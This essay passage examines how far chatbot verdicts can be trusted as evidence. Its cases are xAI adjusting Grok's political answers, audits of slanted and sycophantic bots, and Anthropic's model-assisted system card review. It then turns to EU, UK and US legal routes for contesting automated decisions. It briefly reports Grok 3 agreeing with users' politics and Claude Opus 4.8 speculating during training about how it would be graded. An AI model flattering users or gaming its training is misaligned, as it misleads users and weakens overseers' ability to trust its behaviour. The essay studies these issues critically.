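By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData. The newspaper took the leftward shifts as a sign of the limits on Musk's control.

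One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the prompt from 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* notes that multiple studies support Grok's June statement.

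Replaying old prompts isolates their effect well because the question stays the same. It does not capture everything that X users saw, since the bot on X also reads the surrounding thread and xAI may have changed the model between dates. The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without the extra instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, resembling those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That is a fair reading of the answers that moved right, but the answers that moved left suggest that xAI could not predict everything its instructions would do.

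### Bots built to lean left or right

In the experiments with 705 Americans, He and colleagues examined how such changes affect readers, which the Times test did not. They built two politically slanted fact-checkers from the same model, GPT-5.1, using two of the methods available to an operator. They instructed each bot to reflect a left-wing or right-wing ideology, and they restricted its searches to news outlets on that side, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-wing bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-wing one. Each bot had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

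In the first study, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other bot for four more. In the second, 293 people chose a bot and used it for all eight. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, before and after consulting the bot. The table gives the average change.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Bot assigned | Bot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
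| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. Wrongly approving a false headline had a smaller effect, perhaps because some participants already knew or suspected it was false.

The slant also seems to have affected accuracy. The left-leaning bot labelled 88–91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning bot 80–86%. Both used the same model, so the difference probably came from the sources and instructions. Overall accuracy was high partly because both bots had to cite professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. An operator who wanted a particular result could leave out that requirement.

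The experiments included no unslanted bot for comparison, so they do not show how much the slant itself changed participants' trust. Participants also had more warning than most chatbot users, because they saw examples of each bot's sources beforehand and coloured labels marked every cited outlet as left or right. When they could choose, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one. X users who asked Grok about violence in May and again in July saw no label indicating that its instructions had changed.

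### Evidence that Grok does not simply side with Musk

Grok has often disagreed with its owner. Platformer notes that it contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. It also sided with Altman a month after the July changes. Renault and colleagues found that between February and September 2025, both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. A bot under tight partisan control would be unlikely to produce Grok's ratings.

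xAI's published instructions also call for neutrality. The Grok 4 system prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) covers political questions that try to force a partisan answer or a certain format. It permits Grok to ignore such restrictions and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Under that instruction Grok could have refused a demand like Musk's to ChatGPT, which allowed only a name.

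This evidence rules out a Grok that always favours Republicans, but not a smaller bias towards them. Suppose 40% of the Republican posts people ask about are false, compared with 20% of the Democratic ones. A bot that wrongly approved a quarter of the false Republican posts, and made no other mistakes, would be too lenient on Republicans but would still rate 30% of their posts false, compared with 20% of Democratic posts. Figures covering eight months could also hide the effect of instructions that xAI used for only a few days.

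### Citing a chatbot against its owner

Critics like to quote a chatbot when it contradicts its owner, because the owner is unlikely to have wanted that answer. The argument is sound, though limited. If an operator sometimes adjusts its bot to favour the operator, an unfavourable verdict is stronger evidence than a favourable one because the bot gave it despite those adjustments. For the same reason, when the model tended to flatter Nadia, a reply against her was stronger evidence than one in her favour.

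An AI system's owner can change its answer after critics have started quoting it. When an X user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns, according to WUSF (2025). Anyone who then asked Grok the same question to check a critic's quotation would have got the new answer.

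The first answer is as likely to be right as it was before the change, unless xAI had found new facts or corrected a mistake. But it is harder to use in an argument, because the owner can call it a fault that the company has since repaired, and the critic has no access to the earlier version. A critic who argues from the evidence the bot cited avoids this problem, because xAI cannot edit a court record or a published study.

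Some corrections are legitimate. xAI had good reason to stop Grok from praising Hitler, and an operator that never corrected errors would be worse than one that did. But an operator that says "we fixed a fault" may have repaired an error or changed an answer because the owner disliked it, and outsiders often see only the result.

### Telling an error from an instruction

A model may give a strange verdict because it made a mistake, a user tricked it, somebody at the company told it what to say, or training had an unintended effect. Outsiders can narrow down the cause by comparing replies.

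Anyone checking whether an operator has changed a bot's verdicts needs more than one reply from each version. Suppose a bot sides with Musk on some question 70% of the time and hasn't changed. If someone asks it once in May and once in July, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and they could easily mistake the difference for interference. If they ask 20 times on each date, the share of answers siding with Musk would differ by 40 percentage points or more by chance only about 1% of the time.

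Comparing versions of a system can reveal a change in its answers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July with identical scripts. The simulated users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda scored the answers that took a position from 0, the most opposed to abortion, to 10. Grok 3 usually refused to answer, but when it took a position it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers near the middle, between 3.9 and 4.7, but still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones.

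An audit that counted refusals as a neutral 5 would have missed this, because Grok 3 would have averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 would have averaged 4.72, making both look centrist. Averages can also hide a political slant in written articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok. It scores each sentence of a biography by the probability that its author supports conservatives minus the probability that the author supports liberals, then averages the scores to measure the biography's lean. Grokipedia's version leaned further right for 89% of 572 Republican politicians, by 0.126 on average, and hardly differed for Democrats. Across all 98,013 matched biographies, the average difference was only 0.002.

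Timoneda points out that comparing Grok versions shows that behaviour changed, "not why". xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. Someone who begins to suspect a bot after an update usually can't test the old version.

Comparing answers across interfaces is a better way to test whether the system prompt is responsible. xAI said that the May 2025 modification affected the prompt of the bot on X, so the API would probably have given normal answers to the same questions. The difference between public Grok and Unprompted Grok also suggests that xAI's instructions were responsible. The method fails if the operator runs different models under one name, or if the cause lies in training, which affects every interface. Differences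 between interfaces also aren't necessarily political, because consumer websites and APIs can differ in sycophancy.

Comparing a bot with a rival model can show whether its verdicts are unusual. Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models judge 600 of the records in their Grok sample. Using its judgments as the standard, they found that 50.2% of the posts Grok had called true or false were true, compared with 51.4% by Grok's own verdicts, so Grok was not unusually generous or harsh overall. But individual verdicts can differ even when the totals match, and a company that wanted to protect its owner would need to change only a few verdicts.

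Rival systems do not provide a neutral standard either. In Timoneda's main experiment, with six systems and 7,500 conversations, each company's product handled abortion differently. OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused them all. Anthropic's Claude took a position 35% of the time with strong conservatives and almost never with anyone else. If Grok differs from these systems, any of them could be the outlier. If they all agree, they may share a mistake, since different models make many of the same errors.

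*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rate the neutrality of articles about members of government. The study found closer alignment with Wikipedia than with Grokipedia, and calls this remarkable because Grok wrote Grokipedia. A model's judgments are better evidence when they don't favour its own company's product, for the same reason that a verdict is better evidence when it goes against the person who asked for it.

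These comparisons work best together. If a verdict changes overnight on X but not through the API, and other companies' models reject it, the cause is very probably something the operator did to the bot on X. Finding out whether anyone intended the result requires the company's messages and change records.

### Developers who publish their own models' opinions

An operator can also cite its own model in its favour. The most careful example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, it wrote a system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks. It asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to check whether a near-final draft of the section on alignment (how far the model behaves as intended) fairly summarised what staff had been saying internally.

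Anthropic let Mythos Preview read many of its internal chat channels, including most of the relevant discussion, and direct other copies of the model to help. It asked the model to look for material misrepresentations and omitted concerns, but also to write a publishable summary that left out competitively sensitive information. The model found the draft "broadly accurate and candid", with no false statements and no sign of bad-faith omissions.

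Mythos Preview also criticised the draft. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how its work would be graded, and the draft concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview wrote that the draft should acknowledge that no test specifically targeted attempts to game training. Anthropic published this criticism and agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

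The review deserves some weight. The reviewer saw material that no outsider could, and Anthropic printed the reviewer's main prompt, so readers can check that the question was not obviously loaded. The criticisms are useful whoever made them, because a reader can look through the system card for the missing test. Some evidence also suggests that the reviewer is not strongly biased towards Claude. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that telling the model that Claude had written a transcript changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

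That test covered transcripts, however, and a model could judge those fairly and still judge the company that trained it too leniently. Anthropic tests whether its models favour themselves or their developer, but Claude models run those tests too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic also chose what the reviewer of the draft could read, wrote the question and decided whether to publish the answer, and nobody outside the company can repeat the review.

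Anthropic also disclosed that in earlier attempts the model found its own review of the previous system card and produced a very similar one, so the company had to tell it to avoid such material. Without that disclosure, readers might have taken two matching reviews as independent confirmation.

The company could measure how strongly a clean review indicates an honest draft by secretly adding misleading statements to some test drafts. If the reviewer objected to 90% of the misleading drafts and wrongly objected to 10% of the honest ones, a clean review would be nine times as likely for an honest draft as for a misleading one (0.9 / 0.1). If it objected to only 20% of the misleading drafts, the ratio would be about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.8), and a clean review would be almost no evidence of honesty. Without such figures, outsiders have more reason to follow up the reviewer's specific criticisms than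 to rely on its general approval.

Anthropic has also asked its models about the rules it trains them on. Those rules are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists "several Claude models" among its authors and states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A third-party summary with the same title describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed four models the full constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it. Mythos Preview opened with "yes" every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also consistently endorsed the document, after discussing tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%.

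Endorsement from a model trained on a document is weak evidence that the document is good, because successful training would lead the model to endorse a bad one too. Twenty-five replies from one model are also far from 25 independent opinions. The lower rates for Sonnet and Haiku show that agreement is not automatic, but they may reflect weaker training or a less direct style rather than objections. Anthropic also asked the models what they would change and which provision was weakest, and those answers are more useful because people can assess the reasons for themselves.

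Objections to changes in Claude's constitution could help outsiders hold Anthropic to account if the company had to disclose them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Anthropic commit to consulting Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to saying publicly if it overrules either of them. The model's objection would be weaker protection than Askell's, because Anthropic could train the next version on the revised constitution and then ask again.

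## Legal and practical ways to contest a cited verdict

To contest a cited verdict, a person needs to know that an AI system produced it and to see the question and facts the system was given. She also needs reasons she can respond to and a review by someone with the power to change the result. European law gives people a partial right to each of these, mostly against organisations that make decisions about them. A person shown a screenshot in an argument has almost no such rights, but she can ask for the rest of the conversation and give the screenshot less weight if the other side refuses.

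### Finding out that a system played a part

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that makes such decisions has to tell people so. Anyone can also ask an organisation whether it does, and it normally has a month to reply.

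The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. If an employee approves each decision, the organisation can argue that the article does not apply and that it never had to mention the system. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score for her from SCHUFA, which would not tell her how it had weighed her data. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA claimed that it had not made a decision.

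The Court did not set a threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so this case was fairly easy to decide. A lender whose staff approve a third of low-scoring applicants would have a better defence, but an applicant cannot know the approval rate unless the lender records and discloses it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). It helps a customer chatting with an insurer's bot, but not one who gets a letter from an employee who has read an AI system's score. Article 26 addresses the second situation by requiring organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions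 about them. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness, job applications and eligibility for public benefits.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. They will apply to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began.

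The delay has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". A person whose benefit claim an official refuses based on a score has the opposite complaint, because she must wait another 16 months for the right to be told about the score.

### Seeing the question and the facts

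Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, which normally includes the facts an organisation gave a system about them and the score it got back. The tenant whose records a screening program had mixed up with someone else's could discover the error this way, and Article 16 would entitle her to have it corrected. But Article 15 covers only data about her, so it may not extend to the system prompt or the general instructions an employee typed, which can determine the verdict.

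In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The residents in the Houston explosion case got the prompts of 3M's expert this way. Irish Legal News reports that in his main request he also asked ChatGPT to show how his "background and experience is well suited" to giving the opinion. Walton's first question is about the expert's expertise, and he had ChatGPT draft that answer too. A side that does not suspect the use of AI will not know to ask for the prompts.

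A challenger who never gets the records may still win if the other side has to prove that the system is reliable. Courts in England and the United States handle that burden differently, and neither approach works well for AI.

### The English presumption that computers work

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales currently presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Before 2000, according to the UK government, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document to first prove that the computer was working properly.

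The presumption can be rebutted. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, if someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it was. This first step is modest in principle but hard in practice because the other side usually holds the evidence, as the Post Office did when it used Horizon's figures against subpostmasters. The research project Probable Futures cites the subpostmasters' failure to rebut the presumption as a reason to shift the burden to prosecutors and software developers.

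Some presumption that computer records are accurate can be justified, because courts rely on them constantly and few are in doubt. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation, but criticises the intuition behind it, that machines as impressive as computers must also be reliable. As a compromise, courts could presume that a record is accurate until the other side disputes it, then require the party relying on it to disclose known faults. Under that rule, the subpostmasters could have triggered disclosure by saying that the shortfall was wrong.

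Reform has stalled, so the presumption remains. The ministry called for evidence in January 2025, with a deadline of 15 April. Its page still lists the call as closed, with no outcome, and the government that began it has left office. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not what a device merely records. It also asked only about criminal cases. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office bankrupted, lost in a civil court, so a reform of that scope would not have helped him.

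AI also exposes a flaw in the presumption that computers operate correctly. A till that adds up wrongly has malfunctioned, but a language model can work exactly as its developer intended and still produce a verdict against the wrong person. Proof that a chatbot was operating correctly is therefore almost no evidence that its verdict was right. To assess the verdict, a court would need to know how often the system is right on questions of the same kind.

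### The stalled American rule on AI evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert witness to show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This requirement covers any AI the expert relied on. An AI's verdict is harder to contest when no expert testifies. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

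A committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes a mixed response. Some commenters thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

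In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward and rewrote it instead. The new draft would make three main changes:

- *An expert.* The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof.
- *Notice.* The other side would have to learn of the evidence early enough to have a fair opportunity to respond.
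- *Scope.* The rule would cover "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

The last change could leave out software like Horizon, which added up transactions but made no predictions. The draft would also apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Facial recognition clearly qualifies, but a chatbot's opinion on which of two witnesses is honest might not, because courts are reluctant to hear even human experts on that subject.

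The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

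Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to what an AI told a witness. Courts generally don't let a witness repeat what another person told her, and they would exclude an AI's statements too unless they met the conditions for admitting hearsay from people. The committee had doubted that hearsay was the right tool, since the usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal doesn't depend on cross-examination, though. It would put the burden on the party who wants to repeat the verdict, and an officer who had typed a few facts into ChatGPT would probably fail to meet it.

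### Getting reasons that someone can answer

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be acceptable to tell her how much the assessment would have changed if her data had been different.

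Suppose an agency tells an applicant that her score was 540, that the lender required 600, and that her score would have been 630 without an unpaid bill from 2022. She then knows what to dispute, and if she paid the bill, she can prove it. A statement that the model "considers payment history among other factors" would not tell her what to correct.

The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. A company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The patients who say naviHealth refused to give them nH Predict's reports would have had a stronger position under this rule.

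Its main weakness is that the person must first show that Article 22 covers the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person decides based on a system's output. If a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III significantly harms someone, they can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk requirements, but it depends on the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, so anyone who relied on Article 86 earlier would face that objection. Article 86 also gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision.

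Whether explanations improve decisions depends on whether the reader can check them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. By contrast, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people solving hard mazes followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the AI's route easy to check.

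Both studies tested people who were making decisions with an AI's advice. A person contesting a decision has more reason to look for mistakes and often knows facts that the official does not. The scholars whose humanities grants ChatGPT misread could have corrected the errors if they had seen its explanations. An explanation can therefore help the person contesting a decision even if it does not make officials more careful.

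### Getting a person to reconsider

When the GDPR permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention". If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not require the organisation to name the reviewer, give the reviewer time to review the decision, or choose someone who did not make the first decision.

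In their guidelines, European data protection authorities say that a human's involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, when drivers challenged how Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the regulation. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", so British disputes are likely to depend on the same evidence.

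Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties also start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. They make an override possible, but an employee with 300 files to finish by evening may still approve every one, and Article 14 gives the people affected no right to a second review.

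ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna replied that the system handled simple, inexpensive claims and did not prevent anyone from getting care. But a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no medical judgment.

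In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He thinks such policies can make things worse by making a flawed system look legitimate. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) supports part of his argument. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks. But where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both.

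This suggests that review helps most when the reviewer has something the system lacked, and appeals often provide it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that patients or doctors appealed only about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of prior authorisation in 2023, but insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved, and as with nH Predict, the appealed cases may not be typical. Many appeals included documents that the first reviewer had not seen. This is a reason to let the affected person add evidence, since a second employee who reads the same file and the same score has little reason to reach a different result.

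A person also needs someone who can be held responsible for what the system said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the customer, Jake Moffatt, cited the airline's chatbot, which had told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow this, and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that defence, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees.

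The decision is narrow and does not bind other courts. Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on a statement about the airline's own terms, and he had kept a screenshot of it. Someone who coaxed a chatbot into promising a free flight could hardly claim to have believed the promise. The ruling also does not bind a company to its chatbot's general opinions, so Altman could not have held xAI to Grok's view of him.

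### Records that make a challenge possible

Most of these rights depend on evidence that somebody has to create at the time. People in private disputes can do this voluntarily, and organisations can build it into their software.

*The person citing a verdict should publish the full prompt and transcript.* Many chatbots let users share a whole conversation through a link, which is harder to fake or crop than a screenshot. The person should also give the model's name, the date, any saved instructions and whether memory or web search was on. Readers can then spot a leading question and try a different one. Even a complete transcript doesn't show earlier attempts in other conversations, and it may contain private details about the opponent, who should have a chance to ask for their removal.

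The parties to a dispute can each put their own account to the same system, but they should agree beforehand to drop the verdicts if they conflict. Otherwise each party will keep citing the one that favours them.

Software can require an official to enter a provisional decision and a short reason before it displays the AI's score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar designs with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so staff under time pressure may resist them or type in a meaningless first answer. If the advice comes from a chatbot, the official also has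 to keep their first view out of the prompt.

An organisation should record every AI score, including those nobody cites, along with the employee's opinion before seeing the score, the final decision and the time spent. The AI Act will require organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but those logs need not include the employee's earlier opinion. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when an employee departs from the score, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive. A target for overrides would be a mistake, since employees would meet it by overriding scores at random. It is better to have someone re-examine a sample of files without seeing the scores.

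These records would have shortened the disputes over nH Predict and the humanities grants, but they can also be used as evidence against the organisation that keeps them, so few organisations will keep full records unless a regulator, a court or a contract requires it.

### A refused insurance claim

In an invented example, Marta rents a flat in Vienna. A pipe bursts and ruins furniture worth €3,800. Her home insurer refuses to pay, citing "inconsistencies in the claim" in a letter signed by an employee.

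Marta first needs to know whether a system was involved, so she sends a request under Article 15. The insurer replies that its employee made the decision, but discloses that an outside company gave the claim a fraud score of 87 out of 100. Relying on the SCHUFA ruling, she asks how often staff pay claims that score above 80. She has a strong argument that the score was itself the decision if they paid 6 of the last 400, but a weak one if they paid 150. The AI Act would not help her even after December 2027, because the only insurance uses on its high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

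The copy of Marta's data from the scoring company lists two earlier claims for water damage at her address. The previous tenant made both, before Marta moved in last year. She sends the company her lease and asks it to correct its records.

Next, Marta asks for reasons. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a useful reply would be that the earlier claims raised her score from 31 to 87, and that the insurer investigates any score above 70. She should also ask how many high-scoring claims turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose 20 claims in every 1,000 are fraudulent, and the program flags 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 honest ones. The company can truthfully advertise that it catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, yet 49 of the 65 claims it flags are honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask Marta for receipts, but not to refuse her claim.

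Last, she asks for a person to reconsider, and for that person's name. The reviewer should be someone other than the employee who signed the letter, and should read the lease, the receipts and the plumber's report before looking at any score. If he still refuses, he should be able to point to a specific inconsistency, such as a claim for a sofa bought after the leak.

If the insurer will not reopen the case, Marta can complain to the data protection authority about the score, but the authority cannot order the insurer to pay for the furniture. To get that money, she would have to sue under the policy, and the court would ask whether a pipe burst and what it ruined. She could win with the plumber's report and her receipts without learning how the program works.
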